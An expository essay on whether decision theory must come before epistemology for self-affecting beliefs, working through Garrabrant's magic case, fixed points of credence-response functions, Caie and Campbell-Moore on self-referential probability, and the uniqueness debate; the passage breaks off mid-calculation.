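# Whether Decision Theory Must Come Before Epistemology When Beliefs Affect Their Own Truth

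## The usual order of belief and choice, and the claim that reverses it

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what people ought to believe, and decision theory is the study of what they ought to choose. Most accounts of rational choice put epistemology first. Evidence determines how confident a person should be about each matter of fact, and those degrees of confidence, together with what the person wants, then determine what the person should do.

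Some beliefs do not fit the usual order of belief and choice, because holding them changes the chance that they are true. A hiker who is confident of clearing a chasm may jump better than one who doubts it. What the hiker should believe about the jump then seems to depend partly on the hiker's desire to get across. In 2018 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant concluded from a case of this kind that decision theory must come before epistemology, or at least alongside it.

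### Choosing with credences already in hand

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Evidence is information a person has that bears on whether the proposition is true, such as a forecast or a test result. Utility is a number representing how much the person wants an outcome.

Decision theorists usually use gambles to fix the utility numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If this person likes Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once it is made, the person's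 preferences determine Bangkok's utility.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the person takes that option. The orthodox rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Consider a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. To put numbers on it, suppose that passing is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and studying costs her 10 either way. Her credence that she will pass is 0.8 if she studies and 0.5 if she does not. Then:

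- Expected utility of studying: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
- Expected utility of not studying: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

She should study, because studying affects her chance of passing. The argument that studying is wasted effort whether she passes or fails wrongly assumes that her chance of passing is the same whether or not she studies.

This calculation takes the credences of 0.8 and 0.5 as given. For another student with the same utilities but credences of 0.55 and 0.5, studying has an expected utility of 45 and not studying has 50, so she should not study. With these utilities, studying is the better option exactly when it raises the credence in passing by more than 0.1. Both students apply the rule correctly. If one of them has misjudged the exam, the error is in her beliefs, and the rule for choosing gives her no way to find it. Decision theorists intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia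 of Philosophy explains that normative decision theory offers a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The phrase "how probable an outcome is if the person takes the option" has two readings, and decision theorists disagree about which to use. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the option with the best expected outcome, calculated using credences conditional on choosing that option. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the option with the best expected causal effects. A credence in S conditional on A is the credence in both divided by the credence in A, or P(S and A)/P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. It measures how strongly A indicates S, whether or not A helps cause S. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next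 toss will also land heads, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

The two rules lead the student to the same choice, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the person would take both.

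| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the person cares only about the money and has a credence of 0.99 that the forecast is right, whichever choice they make. On the evidential rule, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the person should take one. On the causal rule, the person should take both, because the choice cannot alter a forecast that already exists. If q is the person's credence that the million is in the box, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever q is.

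Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. They can also accept that someone who sees the problem coming would benefit from developing a disposition to take one box, because the predictor responds to that disposition, while maintaining that actually taking one box is irrational.

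That dispute has run for half a century, but both sides keep the usual order. Each rule starts with credences and utilities and ends with a choice. The two sides disagree about which of a person's credences belong in the formula, but neither offers the formula as a way to arrive at credences.

### Garrabrant's magic case

Garrabrant made his claim in the comments on "Knowledge is Freedom", a post he published on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2018. In the post, he tried to define knowledge in terms of choice. For example, someone who knows whether the sky is blue can follow the plan "press the red button if it is blue, and the green button if it is not", while someone who does not know can press either button but cannot reliably follow the plan.

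Garrabrant's definition generalises this. A policy assigns an action to every environment the agent might be in, and the agent has some set P of policies that it could carry out. Suppose we match each way a fact could turn out with a policy from P. We can combine these into a new policy that, in each environment, does what the policy matching the fact there prescribes. The agent knows the fact if P contains every policy that can be built this way. Garrabrant thus uses a notion from decision theory, what an agent could do, to define knowledge, a notion from epistemology.

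One reader wondered why anybody would want to approach knowledge from that direction. Garrabrant replied that he was confused about decision theory and hoped a new set of concepts would help. He also described a world in which people can use magic if and only if they believe they can. In that world, he wrote, people should believe they can use magic, but they can't adopt that belief unless decision theory comes before epistemology.

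This case is simpler than Newcomb's problem because, on the natural reading, the belief causes the access to magic as well as being a sign of it. If having magic is worth 100 and lacking it is worth 0, then believing scores 100 and not believing scores 0 under both the evidential and causal rules. The difficulty is in writing down the options, because believing is treated here as a choice, as studying was for the student, while on the usual picture a person's beliefs are already in place when they start choosing.

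Abram Demski's post *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory") restates the case with the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which a traveller can reach only by believing that the wall in front of it will let them through. Demski describes the standard picture as one in which probabilities are an input to the process of deciding on actions. He explains that an agent built on that picture has to rely on luck here, because it needs to have started with a prior (its credences before any evidence comes in) on which the magic could work.

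Experience may not correct the unlucky agent's doubt. Because it doubts that it can pass through the wall, it cannot, and if it tries, it fails and gains more evidence for the doubt that stopped it. The lucky agent walks through and finds its confidence confirmed, so both agents have credences that fit what they observe.

### The steps of the argument

Garrabrant's argument takes up three sentences. With the steps that he left to the reader filled in, it runs roughly as follows.

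1. There could be a world in which a person has access to magic if and only if they believe that they can use magic.
2. Someone in that world may want magic and know that access depends on belief in this way.
3. Such a person should believe that they can use magic.
4. Before the person has settled the matter, their evidence does not favour believing over not believing.
5. If a procedure settles belief from evidence alone, and turns to decisions only afterwards, it can therefore arrive at the right belief only by luck.
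6. An adequate theory of rationality must do better than luck.
7. So an adequate theory does not finish with belief before decision begins: decision theory is prior to epistemology or simultaneous with it.

Premise 4 is compatible with the person knowing a good deal about how the magic works, because they know only that if they believe they can use magic, then they can. To infer that they can use it, they would also need to know that they believe they can, which is still undecided. Suspending judgment is not a safe option either, because someone who suspends judgment does not believe and so has no magic.

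A defender of the usual order might try to avoid premise 5 with a hopeful epistemology that includes a rule to believe in one's own powers whenever the evidence doesn't settle the question. This rule would give the right answer in Garrabrant's case, but it would fail when someone wants the magic not to work. Demski's version of the principle covers both cases, saying that people who want the magic to work should believe that it will, and people who want it not to work should not believe that it will. Two people with exactly the same evidence can want opposite outcomes. Any rule that bases belief on evidence alone must give them both the same belief, which will be wrong for one of them. If Demski's principle is right, then what people believe has to depend partly on what they want, at least in cases like these.

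The principle itself, and premise 3 with it, is much easier to dispute. "Should believe" can mean that having the belief would be good for the person, as taking a medicine might be, or that the belief meets the standards proper to belief, whatever those are. A critic can accept the principle in the first sense and reject it in the second, in which case epistemology, as a theory of those standards, still comes before decision theory. One commenter on Garrabrant's post raised a different objection, that the case is unfair because the world in it responds to a person's inner state and not to their decisions.

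Premise 2 also limits what Garrabrant can claim. The person has to know that access depends on belief before they can compare the options, and that knowledge is itself a belief. This makes it hard to maintain that *all* of decision theory comes before *any* of epistemology. Garrabrant's phrase "prior to or simultaneous with" makes a weaker claim, which allows for a single process that works out beliefs and choices together, with neither complete before the other. The argument, if sound, still rules out an epistemology that is complete before any question of choice comes up.

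### What "before" could mean

Another commenter asked whether Garrabrant meant that the theory of how one ought to choose (normative decision theory) comes before the theory of how one ought to believe (normative epistemology). He said he thought so, and made two claims. The first is that an agent's decision system should interact with its epistemic system or sit inside it, rather than act on the output of a self-contained epistemic core. The second is about research. He said that people are confused about both decision theory and "naturalized world models", which are an agent's models of a world that includes the agent itself. He suspected that progress would come from giving up the "epistemics first, decision second" approach and working on both at once.

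These remarks mix several meanings of "before". One is the order of computation, meaning which result an agent has to work out first because the other calculation uses it. The student with the exam works out her credences first. Garrabrant's claim about the design of agents concerns this order, and the magic case also bears most directly on it. Demski describes the reversal in the same terms in *FixDT*, where he writes that "the decision lives inside the computation of probabilities".

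The order of justification can differ from the order of computation. A weather office computes the chance of rain before any farmer decides whether to bring in the hay. But suppose the office's reason for using one forecasting method over another is that farmers who rely on it lose less hay. Then the quality of the choices justifies the way of forming beliefs, even though the beliefs come first. Ordinary decision theory has a partial parallel in its representation theorems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, these theorems show that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, there exist a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities agree with those preferences. A theorist can thus start from preferences and introduce probabilities afterwards, but this does not show that the person's evidence supports those probabilities.

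The last question is the order of inquiry, or which theory researchers should work on first. Garrabrant's claim about research concerns this question, and its answer is fairly independent of the rest. For example, researchers could study belief and choice side by side for years and still conclude that a well-designed agent computes its credences first.

The magic case supports priority more strongly in some of these senses than in others. If its premises hold, it shows that an agent must sometimes use its utilities to compute its beliefs, but not that it always must. Whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday, for example, does not depend on what anyone now believes about it, so an agent loses nothing by working out its credence from the evidence alone. The case also does not establish that the rules for weighing such evidence get their authority from decision theory.

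Garrabrant gave four other arguments for that broader conclusion when the commenter who had called the magic case unfair asked whether he had any. The first was that "spurious counterfactuals", misleading conclusions about what would follow from acts an agent does not take, come from having a proof of what one will do before deciding. The second was that the justification for forming beliefs in a particular way should come from decision theory, as it does in the complete class theorems of statistics. The third was that the right response to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a sleeper who cannot tell one awakening from another, is to stop talking about belief and ask which gambles to take. The fourth was that an agent must at some point think about how to choose what to think about, which requires its decision system to influence its beliefs.

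## How a belief can change the chance that it is true

The magic case has only two attitudes, believing and not believing. Most beliefs that affect their own truth do so by degrees, so a function describes them better. Let p be an agent's credence in a proposition, and let the response function f(p) be the chance that the proposition is true when the agent has that credence. "Chance" here means how likely the proposition is given how the world works, which may differ from how likely the agent thinks it is.

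For most propositions, f is constant. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, it stays at 0.3 whether a farmer's credence in rain is 0.1 or 0.9. Only a credence of 0.3 matches the chance, and because the farmer is a pure observer, they can look for that credence without considering how holding it would affect the chance.

A belief is self-affecting if holding it changes the chance that it, or another proposition the agent has beliefs about, is true. The response function f gives the chance f(p) that a proposition is true when the agent has credence p in it. A credence p is a fixed point of f if f(p) = p, meaning that it matches the chance that results from holding it. If the agent's credence doesn't affect the chance, f is constant and has exactly one fixed point. For a self-affecting belief, f can have one fixed point, several or none.

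Suppose a hiker's chance of clearing a chasm is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is her credence that she will clear it. Her chance rises from 0.3 with no confidence to 0.7 with complete confidence, and it equals her credence only at 0.5. If her credence is 0.9, her chance is 0.66. If she notices this and lowers her credence to 0.66, her chance falls to 0.564. Further corrections bring her credence closer to 0.5, so she can find the only accurate credence by correcting her errors, even though her belief affects its own truth.

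An account that puts belief before choice can therefore handle weak feedback. It has trouble when there are several fixed points, which can happen only if the chance responds more strongly to credence than it does in the hiker's case. If a and b are both fixed points, raising the credence from a to b must raise the chance by exactly b − a. The hiker's chance rises by only 0.04 for every 0.1 of added credence, so she cannot have two fixed points.

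### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs

LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true when someone makes it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely to. The definition also covers unspoken beliefs, such as when thinking "I'm confident" makes a person more confident. The response function f rises with p when a belief is self-fulfilling and falls when it is self-refuting.

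The American philosopher William James gave the best-known self-fulfilling case in *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay he collected in *The Will to Believe* (1897). A climber in the Alps can escape only by a dangerous leap, and he has no evidence that he can make it because he has never tried anything like it. Hope gives him the confidence that steadies his feet, but if he is afraid, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James thought it wise in such a case to believe what one wants to be true, since the belief is one of the conditions for its becoming true. He gave no numbers, but his story suggests that confidence affects the chance of success strongly enough for the hopeful climber and the fearful one each to be right about himself.

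The function f is steeper still for magic with a confidence threshold. Suppose a spell works for someone if and only if her credence that it will work is at least 0.9. Then f(p) is 0 when p is below 0.9 and 1 otherwise, so the fixed points are 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects the spell to work, but it is certain to fail. If she corrects her credence to match that chance, it drops to 0, although raising it to 0.9 would have made the spell work.

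The function f(p) = p lies at the boundary between weak and strong feedback, and it makes every credence a fixed point. The philosopher Hilary Greaves used it in an example about leaping across a chasm. In another of her examples, an employee's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so that f(p) = 1 − p. The employee's belief that she will be promoted is self-defeating, and the only fixed point is 1/2. If her credence is 0.4, her chance of promotion is 0.6, but if she then raises her credence to 0.6, the chance falls to 0.4. She can alternate between the two forever. If she instead moves her credence only halfway to the chance, she reaches 1/2 in one step.

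A belief can also change the chance that a different proposition is true. Suppose half the patients in a trial receive a drug that has no effect of its own. A patient's chance of feeling better is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is her credence that she received the drug. Her credence doesn't affect which pill she received, so the accurate credence is 0.5, and with that credence her chance of feeling better is also 0.5. Certainty that she received the drug would raise that chance to 0.7, but it would be inaccurate. In the climber's case, by contrast, enough confidence is both accurate and useful.

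### Where repeated correction leads

With the function f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, much can depend on an agent's starting credence. This function could arise, for example, when a founder needs money from at least two of three investors. Investors like confident founders, so each one independently invests with probability p, the founder's credence that she will get the money. The chance that all three invest is p³, and the chance that exactly two invest is 3p²(1 − p), so her total chance of getting the money is 3p² − 2p³.

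The fixed points are the values of p for which 3p² − 2p³ = p. This rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose the founder pitches many similar companies at one level of confidence, sees how often she succeeds, and resets her credence to that frequency before the next round. The table follows two founders who do this.

| Corrections made | Credence, starting at 0.4 | Credence, starting at 0.6 |
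|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Both founders follow the same rule and respond correctly to what they see. One becomes nearly certain of failure and the other nearly certain of success, and both end up accurate. If an agent only corrects errors, its starting credence therefore determines which belief it ends up with.

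To the pessimistic founder, her problem looks like ordinary overconfidence. At a credence of 0.4 she succeeds 35.2% of the time, so she seems to be about 5 points too hopeful. But each time she lowers her credence to match her chance of success, that chance falls too. At a credence of 0.352 she is about 7 points too hopeful, and after the next correction about 9.

The slope of f explains why 0 and 1 attract and 1/2 repels. If a credence differs from a fixed point by a small amount e, one correction changes the difference to roughly e times the slope of f at that point. A fixed point therefore attracts if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels if it is above 1 or below −1. The slope of f is 6p − 6p², which is 0 at 0 and 1, and 1.5 at 1/2. Near 1/2, each correction makes the difference about one and a half times as large, so 0.49 goes to 0.485. Smaller corrections do not help the founder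 reach 1/2, because moving toward the chance she observes still moves her credence away from 1/2.

A founder who knows the whole function can skip these rounds, because she can see at once that 0, 1/2 and 1 would each be accurate. However, she can't use her rule of correcting errors to choose among them, since none of the three contains an error. Demski proposes choosing the one with the highest expected utility.

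### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in credence never make the chance jump, then at least one credence matches its own resulting chance. We can see why by plotting the credence p from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and the chance f(p) from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, then drawing the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The fixed points are where the graph of f meets this diagonal. At the left edge, the graph is on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0. At the right edge, it is on or below the diagonal, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

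The same picture shows why the founder's case has a repelling point. If 0 and 1 both attract nearby credences, the graph is below the diagonal just to the right of 0 and above it just to the left of 1. A continuous graph must therefore cross the diagonal from below somewhere in between, and credences on either side of that crossing move away from it.

An agent with beliefs about several connected matters has a probability distribution rather than a single probability. The distribution assigns a probability to each way the world could be, and the response function b takes the distribution the agent holds to the chances that result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers this case, states that every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points,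 and compact if it is bounded and includes its edges.

The probability distributions over any finite number of possibilities form a set of this kind (for three possibilities, a triangle). Convexity matters because it rules out sets with holes, such as a ring. Rotating a ring by a quarter turn is continuous but moves every point. The theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists, but not that there is only one, or that an agent who corrects its errors will reach one.

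Social scientists applied Brouwer's theorem to forecasts before philosophers applied it to credences. A published forecast can change the quantity it predicts. Two papers from 1954 used the theorem to show that some public forecast will still come true if the reaction to forecasts is continuous and the quantity stays within fixed limits. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Herbert Simon considered polls that sway voters toward the predicted winner or loser. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered cases such as a price forecast to which buyers and sellers react.

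As a numerical example of Simon's case, suppose that a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that every point by which a forecast puts her above 50% adds a fifth of a point to her share. A published forecast of 56% would lead to a result of 57.2%, whereas a forecast of 57.5% would be accurate. Real electorates are finite, so vote shares change in small steps and even the best forecast may miss by a few votes. If the bandwagon effect is strong enough for several forecasts to be accurate, a pollster who chooses between them also chooses the result of the election.

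### A jump that leaves no accurate credence

If f is not continuous, it may have no fixed point. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) adapts Greaves's promotion case as an example. Alice will get a promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Then f(p) is 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 for every other p. A fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, since f takes no other values, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. So no credence Alice could have matches the chance it produces. The graph of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

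The direction of the jump matters. The threshold in the magic case is also a jump, but it goes upward and leaves the fixed points at 0 and 1 in place. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a response function that never decreases always has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. Only a belief that is self-defeating over some part of its range can leave the agent with no accurate credence.

Logicians study the same structure in the self-referential sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2", which resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore argues that we should not dismiss the resulting contradiction as a side effect of self-reference. Alice's case supports Campbell-Moore's argument, because it needs no self-referential sentence, only a boss who can tell how confident Alice is.

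The contradiction is between two principles that usually seem harmless. Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, so, for example, a person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Introspection is the principle that a rational person is certain of what her own credences are. Suppose Alice satisfies both and knows how her boss decides. If her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, she is certain that it is, so she should be certain of the promotion, which means her credence is 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, she should be certain that she won't be promoted, which means her credence is 0.

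In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie concluded that, contrary to probabilism, rational credences can violate the laws of probability. He argued for this from accuracy as well as from the conflict with introspection. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by averaging the squared difference between each credence and the truth value of its proposition, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Caie proposed scoring each set of credences in the world that would be actual if the agent held them. For Alice, this gives the following scores, where lower is better.

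| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Promoted? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.5625 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.125 |

If Alice's credences add up to 1, she can't score better than 0.25. The best possible score is 0.125, and she gets it only if she has a credence of 1/2 that she will be promoted and a credence of 1 that she won't be.

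The usual accuracy argument for probabilism counts against these credences because they are incoherent, and for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. In Alice's case, credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are more accurate than 0.5 and 1 whether or not she is promoted. They score 0.5625 against 0.625 if she is promoted, and 0.0625 against 0.125 if she isn't, where a lower score is more accurate. But this comparison assumes that Alice is a pure observer, whose credences don't affect whether she is promoted. In fact, with credences of 0.5 and 1 she is not promoted and scores 0.125, and if she switches to 0.25 and 0.75 she is promoted and scores 0.5625.

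Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis. She does not dispute the calculation. Her complaint is that his criterion demands too much that looks irrational:

- It can require different credences in two sentences that are obviously equivalent. Alice should have a credence of 1/2 in her promotion, but 0 in a trivial rewording of the same claim.
- It can require a failure of introspection. If a proposition is true exactly when one's credence in it is at most 1/2, the best credence in it is 1/2. The agent's credence is then at most 1/2, but she is only half confident that it is.
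- If nothing else limits credences to the range from 0 to 1, it can require negative ones. For a proposition that is true exactly when one's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2, the best credence is −1/4.
- Its recommendations can change with the measure of inaccuracy, even between measures that agree in supporting probabilism in ordinary cases.

The failure of introspection is the most serious problem for Caie's position, because one of his two reasons for giving up probabilism was that it conflicts with introspection. Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's accuracy criterion does too. Someone convinced by the criterion might accept its other unwelcome consequences.

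Campbell-Moore instead judges credences by how accurate they look from the agent's current state. If Alice's credence in her promotion is now 1/3, she is going to be promoted, so the most accurate credence is 1. This approach keeps the ideal of fitting beliefs to the facts, and it never recommends incoherence in this case. But once Alice's credence is 1, she is not going to be promoted, so the best credence becomes 0, which makes 1 the best again. Campbell-Moore accepts that no precise credence is stable here, but she shows that stable states can return if an agent may hold a range or set of credences instead of a single number. The pair of credences 0 and 1 illustrates how this works. Replacing each credence with the one it makes most accurate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which leaves the pair unchanged.

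Another way to deal with the jump is to leave slight uncertainty about which side of it the probability is on. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method of assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences that works like a market. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents, traders buy when the price is below 80 cents and sell when it is above. Once the market has learned the pattern, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that the traders cannot tell whether it is above or below. As far as they can tell, it has about an 80% chance of being below, which matches the price.

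Demski gets a similar result by requiring the agent to believe that the chance varies continuously with its credence, which he interprets as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. If Alice thinks that her chance of promotion falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then 1/2 is a fixed point. But she can't reach it by repeatedly moving her credence all the way to the chance it implies. From 0.501 she would go to 0.45, then to 1, then to 0. She would need to know where the fixed point is or approach it in very small steps. And if her boss actually applies a sharp cutoff, she still won't be promoted at a credence of exactly 1/2, so that credence matches the chance only under her continuous approximation.

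### What a pure observer can take for granted

Sentences of this kind led Garrabrant to suggest that Bayesian probability, in which an agent has probabilistic credences and revises them in light of evidence, suits things that neither affect the agent nor are affected by it. He pictures the world as a network of points, one of which is the agent, with arrows running from causes to effects. Anything with a path of arrows to the agent is in the agent's past, and anything the agent has a path to is in its future. He calls everything else "space-like separated", a term from physics.

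In this picture, the agent has observed the things in its past and needs no probabilities for them. It controls the things in its future, sometimes without wanting to, as Alice controls her promotion. The usual argument for Bayesian probability is that someone who departs from it could have predicted better in every possible world. As Alice's scores show, this comparison changes the credences but holds the facts fixed. Garrabrant concludes that our reasons for liking Bayesian probability do not apply to uncertainty about what we affect.

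One reader objected that none of the theorems behind Bayesian probability involve time, and that detectives and historians need probabilities for the past. This is partly a misunderstanding, since "past" in Garrabrant's sense includes only what has affected what the agent observes. A coin that landed under someone's hand a minute ago counts as separate from the agent until the hand moves. Garrabrant's argument still doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a conclusion can be true in a case that its justification doesn't cover. The founder's three fixed points are all valid probabilities. Alice's case is harder for Bayesians, but it depends on a response that jumps downward.

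The answers to many questions also depend partly on what an agent affects and partly on what it doesn't. Garrabrant suggests that it may be possible to split such a fact into parts. A climber's success depends on both his nerve and the width of the gap, but his confidence doesn't change the width. He can weigh the evidence about the width as a farmer weighs the evidence about rain. If he also learns how confidence affects a jump of that width, he knows his response function and can work out which credences would be accurate if he held them.

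## Whether evidence leaves the choice of belief open

A climber who works out his response function may find several credences that would be accurate if he held them. Garrabrant's argument also requires that it be rational to adopt more than one of them. If the evidence in the magic case permits both belief and disbelief, someone who believes for the sake of the magic breaks no rule of epistemology. If it permits only disbelief, that person gets the magic by believing irrationally, and a defender of the usual order can say that the rules of epistemology had already determined what to believe.

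Philosophers discuss this claim in the debate between uniqueness and permissivism. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a proposition, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows more than one. Most of the debate is about belief, disbelief (believing the negation) and suspension of judgment rather than credences. The usual examples are jurors or scientists who disagree over the same evidence. Self-fulfilling beliefs are a less familiar example, but they threaten uniqueness more directly, because a single person on a single occasion seems free to believe or disbelieve the proposition.

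Balanced evidence alone does not threaten uniqueness. Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, borrows an example in which Carl sees a car pull into his driveway and knows that two of his friends own cars of exactly that kind. He has as much reason to think it is one friend as the other, so it seems that he should suspend judgment. The general rule, which Drake calls "equal-reason agnosticism", is that when the evidence gives someone equal reason to believe a proposition and to believe its negation, suspending judgment is the only rational attitude. One possible explanation, included in Selim Berker's class handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017) and inspired by Mark Schroeder's work, is that the balance is itself a reason to suspend judgment.

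### Beliefs that would come true either way

The rule looks less plausible in a case that Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum published in 2016 and that Ross (2021) examines in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*. God convinces someone that she is all-powerful and can read minds, then promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if the person believes it will rain, and to keep it dry if the person believes it will not. She does not say what will happen if the person suspends judgment. The person has never thought about the weather in Canberra and has no reason to expect to form one belief rather than the other. Each belief would certainly be true, so each seems rational.

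Garrabrant's magic case is slightly different, because a person who suspended judgment and knew how the magic worked would have conclusive evidence for disbelief. Belief and disbelief would be the only attitudes the person could keep after noticing that they held them.

Drake's example is Ian, who has a life-threatening illness. Ian knows that he will survive if he believes he will, and die if he believes he won't. Drake argues that requiring him to suspend judgment makes him knowingly adopt the one attitude that is not certain to be true. In a familiar defence of uniqueness, Roger White argued that if evidence allowed two opposite beliefs, forming one of them would be no better than taking a pill that causes a belief at random, unless one could expect the pill to lead to the truth. Ian's case meets that condition, and so counts against uniqueness, because he can expect whichever belief he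 forms to be true.

Drake stipulates that survival would leave Ian so unwell that he can't decide whether he wants it. This is to address the suspicion that Ian's belief seems reasonable only because it would save his life. Drake also gives an example with nothing at stake. Hannah tries a handstand on a whim, knowing that her belief about whether she will succeed determines whether she does. She doesn't care about handstands but likes to be right, so she forms the belief that she will fail.

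Hannah's case also shows that permissivism alone gives Garrabrant's view little support. Her evidence allows two beliefs, but she has no preference between the outcomes, so she could choose by tossing a coin and lose nothing. A decision rule is needed only if the agent prefers one outcome, as people usually do with magic.

Raleigh, in *Another Argument against Uniqueness* (2017), reaches the same verdict without divine offers or strange illnesses. The example is an android that has just been switched on. All its beliefs are built in, and it knows this. It also knows that any new belief it forms will not be built in. If it now forms the belief "I have at least one belief that was not built in", that belief is true from the moment it exists. Raleigh's principle is that someone who knows that their belief in a proposition would be true may rationally believe it, provided they have no evidence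 that they should not rely on that knowledge. The android may therefore either keep its belief that all its beliefs are built in or form the new belief that at least one is not. This example also avoids a worry about timing. A belief that makes itself true through a chain of causes may be false for a moment first, and it is less plausible that a person may knowingly adopt such a belief.

Drake's principle is more cautious and applies only when the person's evidence does not decisively support the opposite belief. The difference could matter in the magic case, where someone who does not yet believe can tell that they have no magic. Raleigh's principle permits them to believe anyway, while Drake's does not settle whether they may.

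Raleigh also extends his principle to credences. If someone knows that holding a credence of n in a proposition would give it a probability of n, making n a fixed point, they may hold that credence. A converse principle forbids any credence that the person knows is not a fixed point. The founder with three possible investors could rationally adopt a credence of 0, 1/2 or 1. Alice, whose promotion case has no fixed point, could not rationally adopt any precise credence.

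Ross accepts that the Canberra case refutes uniqueness as philosophers usually state it. He replaces it with a restricted version, which covers only attitudes whose accuracy does not depend on whether the person comes to have them. He argues that defenders of uniqueness give up very little by accepting this restriction, because they mainly worry about arbitrary belief, and a belief about Canberra that is certain to be true isn't arbitrary in the way that worries them. The case also doesn't support permissivism about the jurors and scientists that permissivists usually have in mind. But Garrabrant's argument is about exactly the beliefs that Ross leaves out, so the restricted version doesn't weaken it, even if true.

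### Evidence about what one is going to believe

Evidentialism is the view that what it is rational for a person to believe about a proposition depends only on their evidence about it. An evidentialist can object that the examples so far leave out some of the evidence. Besides knowing what each belief would bring about, a person may know which belief they are likely to form.

This answer came up in a dispute on LessWrong over whether truth is the only standard for belief. One participant described a speaker about to give a well-prepared talk. If she expects it to go badly, she will be nervous and stammer, and it will go badly, but if she expects it to go well, she will be focused and it will go well. The participant argued that since either expectation would be correct, the speaker can choose between them only on the basis of her preferences.

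Another participant denied that truth leaves the choice of belief open. On this view, the accurate belief is that the talk will probably go well if she is confident and badly if she isn't. She can combine this with her estimate of how likely she is to be confident. If she can make herself more confident, for example with anti-anxiety medication, she should do so and then revise the estimate.

This is a good reply if confidence is something separate from her expectation about the talk, such as a steady pulse. She can choose to take the medication, as the student chose to study, and work out her credence afterwards. In the original example, however, her confidence is her expectation. Suppose she is confident exactly when her credence that the talk will go well is at least 0.7. The talk then has a 0.8 chance of going well, compared with 0.3 if she isn't confident, so 0.8 and 0.3 are both fixed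 points. If c is her credence that she will be confident, the calculation gives

0.8c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.5c.

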